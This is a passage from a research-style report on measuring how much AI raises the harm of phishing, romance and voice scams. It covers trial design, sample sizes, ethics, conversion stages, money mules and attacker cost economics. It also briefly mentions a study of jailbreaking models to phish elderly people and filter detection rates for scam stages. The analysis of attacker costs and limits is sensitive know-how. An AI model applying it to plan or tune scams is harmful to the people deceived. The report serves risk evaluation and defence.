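
| | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some cues | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many cues | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

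Suppose the invented note telling a lecturer that a seminar has changed rooms has ten cues and scores 6, 6, 4 and 2 on the first four elements. With no prior warning, its rating is 18, which counts as very difficult to detect. If the university has just briefed its staff about phishing, the fifth element might score 4, which lowers the rating to 14 and makes the same email only moderately difficult. Raters must therefore score each email for the people who will receive it, and rescore it when those people get a new warning.

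Rozema and Davis tested the scale in their trial of 12,511 employees. The click rate was 7.0% for emails rated easy, 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard, so the ratings predicted the average response. But difficulty explained only 0.7% of the variation in who clicked. That figure is low partly because clicks are rare, which makes it hard to predict from any feature of an email whether a given person will click.

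The ratings also involve judgment. Rozema and Davis list a fake bounce message from Google and a fake notice about a restricted phone, both with 16 cues and high alignment, but they class the first as easy and the second as medium. Under NIST's guide, both would be moderately difficult.

Rozema and Davis question whether the scale will remain useful for AI-written phishing, which may lack the usual mistakes. This concern seems fair for some cues, but only two of the 23 kinds of cue are errors and inconsistencies in the message, and a perfectly written email can still contain a disguised link or a false deadline. Evaluators can use the scale to avoid giving one author an obviously easier lure, but it is too coarse to correct for differences between lures after the trial, because emails in the same category can have very different click rates.

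### Giving both authors the same topics

A better solution is to have the AI and the human write about the same topics. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) did this with 9,129 employees of a large public university in Texas. In lateral phishing, the attacker writes from a hijacked account inside the organization, so the sender looks genuine. The researchers gave GPT-4 and a communications professional identical instructions for three emails. One appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor, one offered glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse, and one offered a job.

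| Topic | Human | AI | AI minus human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message from supervisor | 334 of 1,541 (21.7%) | 318 of 1,490 (21.3%) | −0.3 (−3.3 to 2.6) |
| Eclipse glasses | 106 of 1,591 (6.7%) | 153 of 1,479 (10.3%) | +3.7 (1.7 to 5.7) |
| Job offer | 68 of 1,520 (4.5%) | 73 of 1,508 (4.8%) | +0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| All three | 508 of 4,652 (10.9%) | 544 of 4,477 (12.2%) | +1.2 (−0.1 to 2.5) |

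The topic of the message affected the click rate much more than whether the AI or the human wrote it. Switching from the job offer to the supervisor's message raised the click rate by about 17 percentage points, while the largest gap between the AI and the human was less than four points.

Bethany and colleagues mark the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant, but it falls just short. Their test statistic of 1.84 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, which is above their threshold of 0.05 even before correcting for multiple tests. The AI's advantage on the eclipse email is much clearer, but that test compares one AI email with one human email, and another email from either source might have done better or worse.

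The researchers also edited the human drafts to match the AI's in sender, subject, personalization and urgency. Like assigning the lure, this isolates the quality of the writing, but it removes any advantage the professional gained from choices such as the level of urgency.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only if the evaluator keeps everyone in them, including the people who ignored the email. Counting clicks only among people who opened the job offer gives 8.2% for the human's email and 10.2% for the AI's, an apparent lead for the AI. But 55% of recipients opened the human's email and 47% opened the AI's, so the two groups of openers may not be alike. The tracking software also misses some openings because some email programs block it.

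*The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written emails and QR-code phishing ("quishing"). According to a review by Czybik and colleagues, the study had 36,699 participants in organizations of various sizes. Click rates exceeded 30% in some cases, particularly at smaller companies, and the AI-written emails sometimes outperformed traditional ones. Like the Texas study, it used fixed templates rather than personalizing emails for each recipient.

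A rate above 30% is about eight times what the generic AI email achieved in Braunschweig. The lures, workplaces, senders and warnings all differed, so this ratio doesn't show how much more persuasive one AI was than the other. An evaluator should compare AI with humans within a single trial, then check whether the gap is similar in other trials.

### How many people and how many lures

Suppose an attacker's emails get a 4% click rate without AI, and an evaluator wants to know whether AI raises it to 6%. Two points may sound small, but it means half as many clicks again. If p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

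**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

For 4% and 6%, the term in square brackets is 0.0384 + 0.0564 = 0.0948. Dividing by 0.02², or 0.0004, gives 237, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 1,860 people per group. If one email in ten bounces, the evaluator has to send about 2,070 emails per group.

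| Click rate without AI | Click rate with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 4% | 6% | 1,860 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,840 |
| 20% | 22% | 6,510 |
| 4% | 5% | 6,740 |

The same two-point difference takes more people to detect as click rates approach 50%, because results vary more by chance. Detecting a difference half as large takes nearly four times as many people. Ho and colleagues wanted 90% power to detect a five-point difference at any control-group rate from 10% to 50%, which required 2,095 people per group. They had nearly 4,000 in each, still too few to detect a two-point difference reliably at the higher rates in that range.

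A trial can have many participants but too few in the comparison that matters. Czybik and colleagues had 7,741 participants, but only 264 staff with public profiles received the generic AI email, so the trial had 80% power only for differences of more than about 4.5 points. Without recruiting anyone else, the researchers could have divided most of the staff with profiles equally among the AI-personalized arm and the two generic arms. Each arm would then have had about 1,300 people, and the interval for the gain over generic AI would have been about a third narrower. The 3,731 people without profiles add very little to that comparison, so the university could have left them out of the research.

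The formula also assumes that the only source of chance is who happens to receive each email. If the evaluator wants to compare AI with humans on phishing in general, the choice of lures is another source. In the Texas study, the gaps between AI and human for the three topics were −0.3, 3.7 and 0.4 points. The overall gap for those specific topics is 1.2 points, give or take 1.3. If the topics are instead treated as a sample of all the topics an attacker might choose, the average is still 1.2, but the margin of error grows to about 5.3 points because there are only three topics, despite the nine thousand recipients.

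An evaluator with 9,000 recipients would learn more from 30 topics, with 150 people per author on each topic, than from three topics with 1,500. The AI and the human authors should each cover every topic, and the evaluator should compare them topic by topic before averaging.

### Consent, deception and withdrawal

Researchers normally tell people what a study involves, ask for their consent and let them leave at any time. In a phishing trial, researchers cannot tell people everything without changing the result, because people who know that a message is fake will not respond to it naturally. Heiding and colleagues asked for consent but told their volunteers to expect marketing emails. Researchers in the larger trials used phishing exercises that an employer already ran, and did not ask each employee for consent.

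| Trial | What staff knew | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | A briefing a week before and a debriefing afterward | University management, the elected staff council and data protection officers; neither institution has a research ethics board |
| Bethany and colleagues | Phishing exercises were routine | A committee of more than eight university staff approved the emails; the ethics board decided that the project did not need its oversight |
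| Ho and colleagues | Exercises would happen, but not when | Security, legal and compliance teams; the ethics board ruled that it was not human subjects research |
| Rozema and Davis | Exercises were a condition of employment | The company and the university's ethics board, which ruled that it was not human subjects research |

The usual defense of these experiments is that employees would have received phishing emails anyway, so the research adds little risk. This is convincing when researchers only analyze anonymous results from an existing program, but weaker when they change what people receive. Czybik and colleagues gathered public information on about 4,000 people and had AI write a profile of each one, which ordinary training would not have involved. They kept this data on their own secured servers, read every email before it went out, removed four that were inappropriate, and promised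 to delete the profiles after the study.

Nobody could withdraw from that trial, because the researchers recorded clicks anonymously and so could not find and delete one person's result. The staff council had insisted on anonymity so that managers could not punish anyone for clicking. The researchers put anonymity first but say that others should not treat this choice as a general template. Printing a random code in each email, keeping no list of who received which code, and deleting the result for any code that a recipient sends in anonymously might partly solve the problem. However, people who had already deleted the email could not use this method, and if those who clicked were more likely to withdraw, the measured click rate would be too low.

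Debriefing can also conflict with the experiment's design. The medical center's control group could not receive any training, so anyone in it who clicked saw only an error page. The study had no later debriefing, so some of them may never have learned that the email was a test. An evaluator could avoid this by telling everyone about the test after the last email has gone out, as Czybik and colleagues did.

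Employees may also worry about their jobs. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that their results would not affect their employment. At the Texas university, anyone who entered data on the fake page had to complete extra training within two weeks, or their manager would be told. An evaluator who is only comparing AI with human attackers has no reason to report individual employees to their managers.

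Limits on lures protect people from distress, but they also affect the results. Rozema and Davis left out fake family emergencies at the company's request. Real criminals can use them, so if AI is especially good at emotional stories, trials with these limits will miss part of its effect.

Surveys avoid most of these problems because participants can know that they are judging messages. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) used a survey to study how people's judgments of AI-written spear phishing change as the messages draw on more workplace information. Participants said what they would do, which the researchers distinguish from clicks in the field. An evaluator could first survey consenting volunteers to narrow down the topics and correct obvious flaws, then run a field experiment only for the comparisons that need data on real behavior.

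The size of the trial is also an ethical question. Calculating the sample size in advance, for the exact comparison they plan to report, helps evaluators avoid deceiving people in a trial too small to give a usable result, or deceiving more people than necessary.

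## From a click to a loss, and scams that need long conversations

A phishing trial usually stops when somebody clicks. In a real attack, the victim still has to type in a password, the password has to open the account, the account has to hold something worth taking, and the attacker has to move the money where the bank can't recover it. The share of clicks that lead to a loss depends on all these steps. An AI system that doubles the number of clicks doubles the losses only if the later steps work as well on the additional people who click as on those who would have clicked anyway.

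### The stages of an attack

| Stage | What to count | Why an advantage may disappear here |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Messages that reach an inbox | Filters block them |
| Click | People who open the link | Recipients ignore or report the message |
| Password entry | People who submit a password | Curious clickers leave when they see a login page |
| Second login factor | Logins that would succeed | The account also asks for something else, such as a code from the owner's phone |
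| Use of the account | Accounts with money or useful access | Many accounts hold little of value |
| Cash-out | Money that reaches the attacker | The attacker has no safe way to receive more |
| Recovery | Money still missing at the end | The bank reverses the payment |

An evaluator can measure the first three stages in a workplace trial with an imitation login page that records each submission without keeping the password. The IT department can then look up how many of those accounts would have required a second factor. Data on the remaining stages usually have to come from banks or from real attacks.

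Suppose one attacker sends 100,000 emails written by people and another sends 100,000 written by AI. These invented figures cover both campaigns from start to finish.

| | Human-written | AI-written | AI as a multiple of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 90,000 | 90,000 | 1.0 |
| Clicked | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2.0 |
| Entered a password | 1,800 | 2,700 | 1.5 |
| Login succeeds | 720 | 1,080 | 1.5 |
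| Account worth draining | 360 | 540 | 1.5 |
| Money moved out | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Money still missing after the bank acts | 140 | 140 | 1.0 |

The AI's advantage shrinks for two reasons. Its emails attracted more people who were only curious, so 30% of those who clicked entered a password, compared with 40% for the human-written emails. Later, neither attacker can move money out of more than 200 accounts. If both could do this with 1,000 accounts, the AI would cause 1.5 times as much harm as the human. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether a stage removes a fixed share of cases or caps the number that get through.

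An AI system that gets no more clicks than a human attacker might still be better at reassuring a victim who hesitates at the login page. A trial that ends at the click would not detect this advantage.

Outcomes at later stages are closer to the harm, but they are rarer, so it takes more people to measure them. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a 50% increase takes about 1,470 people per group if 5% would click without AI, 3,820 if 2% would enter a password, and 52,000 if 0.15% would lose money. Password entry is often the best compromise between closeness to the harm and sample size.

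### Evidence on what follows a click

Companies that sell phishing exercises have a lot of data on password entry. The security company Fortra analyzed simulated attacks on 14 million recipients and found that 5.42% clicked and 1.99% submitted a password, according to Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026). If both figures cover the same emails, about 37% of the people who clicked submitted a password.

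*A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, by the phishing-training company Pistachio, recommends tracking password entry and reporting alongside clicks. Pistachio sent 2,473,158 simulated attacks in a year, but its findings come from the 123,692 users at the 648 organizations with a full year of records. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, presents the analysis as covering all 2.47 million attacks. On their first test, 1.57% of users gave up their credentials. Click rates peaked after about six months, when the tests were hardest, so a change in click rate alone did not show whether people had become more careful. The analysis supports measuring the stages after a click, but it gives no estimate of AI uplift because it doesn't compare AI with human authors or follow anyone to a financial loss.

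A single recipient who reports a message can end an attacker's campaign. Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* gives a reporting rate of 10%. If ten people at a company receive the same email and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 35% chance that nobody does. With 50 recipients, that chance falls to about 0.5%. An AI system that writes a different message to each person could make it harder for the security team to find the rest of the campaign after one report. Evaluators should therefore record when people report a message and how many of the other messages the security team then finds.

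*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known measurement of how often spam emails lead to website visits and sales. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a spam-sending network of hijacked computers, and changed the links in its emails to lead to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. This let them measure responses to real spam without sending any extra. One campaign, which Herley also used as an example, advertised an online pharmacy in 350 million emails. About 10,500 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, which is one attempted purchase for every 375 visitors, or every 12.5 million emails.

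These rates are a poor guide to targeted deception, since the emails were generic and the buyers wanted a product. The copied site also took no payment details, so nobody knows how many of the 28 purchases would have gone through. However, the study shows that measuring later stages also largely avoids the problem of false clicks from security software, as long as the evaluator counts something that only people do. Automated programs made 87% of the requests to the site, not counting images, but none completed a purchase.

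*Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) provides rare evidence on how often real attackers take over accounts. The researchers studied 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organizations in 2018. Attackers had hijacked 154 of the employees' accounts and used them to send phishing emails, mostly to large numbers of people. The emails from only 17 of these accounts appear to have led to further hijacked accounts, at least 23 in total.

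The researchers report a median of one newly hijacked account for every 542 colleagues contacted. This median must cover only the 17 attackers who succeeded, because most of the 154 hijacked no new accounts. The most efficient attacker hijacked one account for every 26 colleagues contacted. Together, the 154 attackers contacted 41,740 colleagues, or about 1,800 for each new account.

In Fortra's simulations, by comparison, about one recipient in 50 gave up a password. Filters, reports, second login factors and differences between the emails could explain some of this 36-fold gap. Undercounting is probably another cause, because Ho and colleagues could identify a new victim only if the attacker then sent phishing emails from that person's account. They missed attackers who quietly read the mail or redirected a payment. An evaluator shouldn't use the ratio as a conversion rate, but it is a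 reason not to assume that every stolen password leads to a stolen account.

The 2018 attackers also rarely personalized their emails, although they could read the mailboxes they had hijacked. Only 7% of the incidents involved content specific to the recipient or the organization, and only three of the 180 addressed people by name. The researchers infer that attackers saw more value in reaching many people than in researching each one. AI could remove that trade-off, so there may be more room for uplift here than in attacks that criminals already personalize. Some attackers did put effort into following up, for example by replying to recipients who asked whether an email was genuine, and AI could do that too.

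### Money mules

A thief who sent money directly from a victim's bank account to their own would be easy to trace, and the bank could reverse the payment. Attackers therefore use money mules, who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on, often without realizing they are helping a thief. Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, work through a theft of $100. The mule receives the $100, keeps $10 as commission and sends $90 abroad in an irreversible transfer. When the victim notices, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $100 back from the mule, who loses $90. If the mule can't pay, the bank bears the loss.

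The refund comes from a US rule called Regulation E, which limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized transfers to $50 if they report the loss within two days of discovering it. An evaluator who counted only what phished consumers lose would therefore miss most of the harm. Counting all the money that is never recovered, whoever bears the loss, is a better measure.

Florêncio and Herley argue that attackers have plenty of stolen passwords but too few money mules. They point out that criminals sold access to bank accounts for around 5% of the balance, which would make no sense if emptying an account were easy. Attackers also favored targets where money was easy to move. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites targeted PayPal, while the four largest US investment firms, which held far more money, together attracted less than 1% of attacks. *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* likewise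 concludes that passwords are not the bottleneck, because customers can always dispute a transfer that needed only a password.

If this is right, a small fall in the number of stolen accounts would not reduce fraud, and AI could steal many more passwords without adding to losses. The limit of 200 accounts in the invented example works this way.

The low prices are ambiguous evidence, though. In earlier work, the same two researchers suggested that stolen passwords are cheap because criminals cheat each other, which drives down the price of everything they sell. The argument also fits consumers better than companies. Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers online crime, objected that the main victims are small and mid-size business owners, who are liable for their losses. The blogger jabenninghoff (2012) recounts his objection in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*. And the analysis dates from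 2010, when cryptocurrency barely existed.

AI might also relieve the shortage of mules, because recruiting them takes persuasion. If mules are the bottleneck, testing how well an AI system writes fake job offers to potential mules may reveal more about future losses than testing its fake password-reset emails. Nobody seems to have run such a trial. Evaluators could also track the black-market prices of stolen logins and mule accounts. If AI made logins much cheaper while mule accounts became more expensive, that would suggest cashing out was still what limited losses.

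### Taking more from each victim

Even if the number of victims can't rise, AI might increase what each one loses. Carlini and colleagues describe the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of preparing the attack. Criminals who attack at scale have to treat everyone alike. With ransomware, for example, they lock people's files and demand payment to unlock them, which fails against anyone with a backup. With a model that could read everything on a device, they might instead work out what each victim would pay most for.

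They tested part of this idea on half a million old emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of its finds were correct. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300, and almost a third of its finds were wrong. The scanning tool cost $1.50 to run on all the emails, while the cheaper models cost $60 to $100, or roughly 40 to 67 cents per employee. The researchers calculated that the model was worth the extra cost if a password was worth more than 40 cents, assuming that removing the false finds cost nothing.

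A model also found evidence of an executive's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Blackmail isn't deception, but a scammer could use the same kind of search to learn how much money someone has and whose requests they usually obey. The experiment shows that models can find valuable information, but it involved no real victims and no payments, so it doesn't show how much more money criminals would make from that information.

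In the invented example, an attacker with 540 accounts to choose from could drain the 200 richest, which would increase the harm without adding victims. This works only if the limit is on the number of accounts the attacker can drain. If the limit is on the amount that money mules can forward before their banks become suspicious, choosing richer victims won't increase the harm. A trial of cash-out should therefore record dollars as well as cases.

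### Romance scams

Romance-baiting scammers persuade victims to send money themselves, so they don't need to steal a password. Most of the effort goes into weeks or months of conversation. Gressel and colleagues divide the work into three stages: finding people who respond ("hook"), building trust ("line"), and getting them to invest in a fake scheme ("sinker").

They interviewed the 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 had more senior or specialist roles. The 87% figure for staff who do the scripted work of the first two stages comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, so the share may be different elsewhere.

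The researchers also compared AI with human operators directly. They enrolled 32 volunteers in a study of how people form relationships online, and 22 finished. Each volunteer exchanged platonic text messages with two partners for seven days, without knowing that one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform.

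In *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), ten of the 22 volunteers did what the AI asked, and four did what the human asked. The volunteers also trusted the AI more, rating it 3.78 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.31 for the human.

The result for trust is fairly strong, with a p-value of 0.007, but the result for compliance is less certain. Because every volunteer met both partners, the right test uses only the people who complied with one partner and not the other. The p-value is 0.03 if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and at least 0.07 if any of them didn't.

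The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked volunteers to try a productivity app it said it had programmed. People may be more willing to try a friend's app as a favor than to download a recommended game. The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests would have made volunteers suspicious. They could have avoided both problems by swapping the requests for a randomly chosen half of the volunteers.

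The human baseline was probably weak too. Gressel and colleagues write that they recruited the human partners from a university and gave them six hours of training, although Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams. They acknowledge that these partners lacked the months of practice and the desperation of real scam workers. The partners also did the job as part of their normal duties, whereas the AI was available all day, which may help explain why volunteers sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. Constant availability is an advantage of AI, but a scam compound whose staff work in shifts could also offer it.

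This trial is still the most informative on romance scams, because it had a human baseline, lasted for days and measured an action. It provides good evidence that an AI system can build trust at least as well as a briefly trained person. It is still unknown whether the system would match an experienced scammer, or whether the extra trust would lead victims to send money.

### Voice scams

Phone scams are also expensive, because a human caller can talk to only one person at a time. In the largest recent study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 US adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls and asked how they would respond. The calls used six AI voice systems, with human recordings for comparison. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply. The rate reached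 36% for calls that appeared to come from a relative in distress.

Some of the AI voices, especially one called Sesame, got ratings similar to or slightly better than the human voices. This provides a human baseline only for how a prepared call sounds. A recording can't answer a question or calm someone who is about to hang up, so the study did not test the part of a scam call that takes the most skill. People may also misjudge how they would respond to a real call.

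Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger is cheap automation rather than unusual persuasiveness. In their model, human callers on US wages lose money, while several of the AI systems make a profit. But human phone scammers exist, so many must earn lower wages or get better results than the model assumes. An evaluator who used US wages as the baseline would overstate how much AI adds. Nobody in the survey paid anything, so the profits also depend on an assumed conversion rate.

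Two studies from 2024 used live AI callers but had no human callers to compare them with. In one, *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, participants played a secretary who held made-up confidential information. With no specific warning, 46 out of 60 (77%) disclosed some of it. The rate fell as the instructions to protect the information became more explicit. People have less reason to be careful with a fictional company's secrets than with their own savings, so the effect of the warnings is more useful than the 77% rate.

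*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) followed the attack much further. The team checked on real websites whether the AI had logged in or transferred money. A researcher played a gullible victim, so the study tested whether the AI could complete the steps, not whether it could persuade anyone. The team reported the cost only of the calls that succeeded, which makes the attacks look cheaper than they are. If two calls out of five succeed and every call costs $1, the cost per success is $2.50, not $1.

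*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested whether people can recognize an AI voice and found that listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But this doesn't show whether they would do what the voice told them. In the survey by Heiding and colleagues, the best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed. Someone might hang up on a voice that sounds human, or follow instructions from an automated system because banks use those too.

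Legitimate businesses make calls that end in real payments, so they can provide evidence that scam researchers can't ethically collect. AI Directory's *Study finds AI debt collection callers persuade less than humans* summarizes a working paper on overdue consumer loans. The AI callers could understand borrowers and answer their questions, but they were much less effective than human callers at getting people to pay. The result may not carry over to fraud, because borrowers know they owe the money, but it does show that an AI system can converse competently and still do badly at collecting money.

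### Older people

Older people are an important group to test because they can lose so much. Americans aged 60 and over reported almost $4.9 billion in online fraud losses in 2024, or about $33,000 per victim, according to FBI figures cited by Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*

Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organizations in California. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 18%) clicked on a link. The link led to a page explaining the study, so nobody gave up a password or any money, though Heiding and Lermen describe these 12 people as "compromised".

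Because the study had no human-written emails and no younger volunteers, it cannot show whether AI deceives older people better than a human scammer does, or whether older people are more vulnerable to AI than younger people are. Answering both questions would take a trial that sends AI-written and human-written emails with the same lures to both age groups. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more cautious.

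One of the people who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. A study of clicks would count both the researchers' attempt and the real scam as successes, although the real scammer got nothing.

### Measuring a long conversation

For scams that depend on conversation, the most useful measure is the number of people who comply per hour of human work. Suppose t is the hours of chat work per person contacted, s is the share of people whom the chat workers pass on to senior staff, u is the senior hours spent on each of those people, and p is the share of them who pay. Then:

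**payments per hour of human work = (s × p) / (t + s × u)**

The invented figures below compare two operations that each start conversations with 1,000 people.

| | Human chat workers | AI with human supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Chat work | 12,000 hours | 600 hours |
| People passed to senior staff | 50 | 30 |
| Senior work, at 10 hours each | 500 hours | 300 hours |
| People who pay | 20 | 12 |
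| Payments per 1,000 hours | 1.6 | 13.3 |

The AI persuades 40% fewer people, but the operation gets about eight times as many payments per hour of human work. The remaining human work then matters much more. Senior staff do 4% of the work in the first operation and a third of it in the second. Even if the AI needed no supervision, payments would only triple, to 40 per 1,000 hours of human work. And if skilled closers are as scarce as money mules, the operation may not have enough of them to handle all the extra victims the AI finds.

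To fill in such a table, an evaluator should log all the time people spend supervising, correcting and taking over from the AI. The human baseline should account for workers in scam compounds handling dozens of conversations at once, so that each victim takes up only part of a worker's hour. A few compounds are already testing AI tools that help one worker answer several people at a time, so the realistic comparison may be between workers who use a little AI and workers who use a lot.

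The handover to senior staff also affects how evaluators should test safeguards. If a person takes over before anyone mentions money, the model handles only friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues ran invented dialogues through Llama Guard 3, a filter made by Meta. It flagged 98% of tax scams but only 2% of the early stages of romance scams, and the researchers judged those flags to be mistakes. Anthropic told Greenberg that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers complete scams, including the request for money. Separate results for each stage would show how well the model responds before money comes up.

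Evaluators should also record drop-out by day, because small daily differences compound over a long scam. If a share d of the remaining people stop replying each day, the share still talking after D days is (1 − d)ᴰ. Suppose an AI system loses 5% of people a day and a human attacker loses 3%. After a week, the AI has kept 70% of them and the human 81%. After 30 days, the AI has kept 21% and the human 40%, almost twice as many.

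The trial by Gressel and colleagues could not measure drop-out, because it asked volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, and the ten who withdrew left both partners at once. To measure it, an evaluator would assign each person at random to one partner, let them stop replying whenever they liked, and keep everyone in the count from the first message. People still talking on the last day would count as still at risk, not as successes.

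The cost of an hour of scam work depends on who would do it without AI. Automation may save nothing for compounds where trafficked workers are still cheaper than AI. One of the researchers told Greenberg that some compounds also collect ransoms for releasing those workers. Erin West, a former prosecutor who leads an anti-scam organization, pointed out that a scammer with AI could work from a two-bedroom apartment. If police closed the compounds, their owners would have to choose between AI and paid staff, and the same model could then provide much more uplift.

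## Combining cost, volume and success into one estimate

To estimate marginal uplift, an evaluator has to combine click rates, conversion rates and costs in one calculation. The evaluator has to list what each kind of attack costs, identify what limits the number of victims the attacker can reach, calculate the harm with and without the AI system, and estimate how uncertain the result is.

The German university trial by Czybik and colleagues is a good test case because it tested AI-written and human-written emails on the same kind of staff and recorded the time and money spent on each. It did not track what happened after the click, so the estimate's inputs for later stages have to come from other sources.

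### Listing the costs

An attacker pays once to set up an attack, then pays for each message and for following up each click. Let F be the setup cost, N the number of messages, a the cost of each message, b the cost of following up a click, s the success rate and k the conversion rate. Then:

**cost per success = F/(N × s × k) + a/(s × k) + b/k**

Only the setup term shrinks as the attacker sends more messages.

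At the university, the AI emails cost about 3 cents per person to write. To produce emails for 4,010 people, Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on web searches and used a graphics processor for 50.5 hours, which they estimate would cost about $100 to rent. That is about 45 seconds of machine time per person. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a budget of $150 for 3,310 people, or about 4.5 cents per person. Neither figure includes the work of building the system.

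Other published costs cover different tasks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* reports $0.002 to $0.004, which covers only generating the email. Heiding and colleagues count $0.04 for research and writing with commercial models, plus $0.01 for web domains, because a new domain costs about $1 and spam filters tend to flag it after about 100 emails. An evaluator who compares these figures without checking what they include could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

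The human author at the university took seven minutes per email. The table prices that time at three hourly wages from Heiding and colleagues: the US average of $34.55, the Russian average of $5.47, and a global average of $2.25. Their preprint used the Russian average as its low wage because more spam comes from Russia than from any other country, and the journal version replaced it with the global average. Attackers pay for emails that bounce, so the click rates here are shares of all emails sent, 10.0% for the AI and 24% for the human.

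| | AI | Human at $2.25 an hour | Human at $5.47 an hour | Human at $34.55 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per email | $0.03 | $0.26 | $0.64 | $4.03 |
| Cost per click | $0.30 | $1.09 | $2.66 | $16.80 |
| Cost of writing to all 4,010 people | $120 | $1,050 | $2,560 | $16,160 |
| Clicks from all 4,010 people | 400 | 962 | 962 | 962 |
| Click value above which the human earns more | n/a | $1.66 | $4.34 | $28.52 |

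A click from a human-written email costs between 4 and 56 times as much as one from an AI-written email, but the human-written email would get 562 more clicks from the same staff. At $5.47 an hour, those extra clicks cost about $2,440, or $4.34 each, so it pays to hire a person if a click is worth more than that. The lower wages may be unrealistic, because the email's human author was a senior researcher with expertise in phishing who could probably earn more than $5.47 an hour.

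Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI "clearly surpasses manual efforts in both effectiveness and efficiency". Their results support this for clicks per dollar, but not for clicks per email. They also say that manual attacks do not scale. Doubling the number of recipients does double the work, but one person could write to all 4,010 in about 12 weeks, so a small gang could manage it.

The other two terms in the formula reduce the AI's advantage. Suppose 2.35% of clicks end in a loss. Counting only the cost of messages, each success costs about $13 with AI and $113 by hand, with labor at $5.47 an hour. If following up each click takes $1 of labor, both figures rise by about $43, and the ratio of human to AI cost falls from nine to less than three.

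Setup costs matter most for small attacks. If the university system had cost as much to build as Heiding and colleagues' tool ($16,120), the AI would cost less per success than a person only after about 69,000 emails if the person earned $5.47 an hour, or 9,800 at the US wage. It would make little sense to build such a tool to attack one university, though attackers might use one they already had.

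### Finding the binding limit

How many successes an attacker will have depends on which runs out first: labor, targets or the capacity to cash out. Cost per success does not measure this.

The next table applies each limit to an attacker who would otherwise write by hand. It uses the university's click rates, a conversion rate of 2.35% and a loss of $136 per victim. The last two numbers come from Heiding and colleagues' profit model and are only placeholders.

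| What runs out first | Emails by hand | Emails with AI | Victims by hand | Victims with AI | Marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor: 40 hours a week, with unlimited targets | 343 | 13,440 | 1.9 | 31.5 | $4,000 a week |
| Targets: 4,010 staff | 4,010 | 4,010 | 22.6 | 9.4 | −$1,800 |
| Cash-out: five victims | 887 | 2,134 | 5 | 5 | $0 |

When labor limits how many emails an attacker can send, AI adds a lot of harm. The person can write 343 emails in a working week, while one graphics processor running day and night can write 13,440. The AI's emails are less than half as effective, but there are 39 times as many, so the number of victims rises about 16-fold.

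Once labor no longer limits the attacker, something else soon will. At that speed, the AI would finish with the university's staff in about two days, and the attacker would need another list of targets. If the attacker could cash out only five victims a week, the weekly uplift would fall from $4,000 to about $420. An evaluator therefore has to remove the labor limit, find the next one, and recalculate the uplift.

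When targets are the limit, switching from human authors to AI reduces harm, because each person on the list is less likely to click. When cash-out is the limit, the switch doesn't change the harm, but it saves the attacker about $500, because finding five victims takes $64 of computing instead of 103 hours of writing by hand. As in the earlier cash-out example, the AI could still add harm if the attacker used the saved hours for cashing out.

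### What the attacker would have sent instead

Uplift can be negative even though attackers can drop a tool that doesn't help them, because a tool can increase their profit while reducing the harm to victims. In the second row of the table, writing by hand takes $3,080 from victims and costs $2,560 in wages, for a profit of about $520. Using the AI takes only $1,280 from victims but costs $120, for a profit of $1,160, so an attacker with no other use for the time would switch to it.

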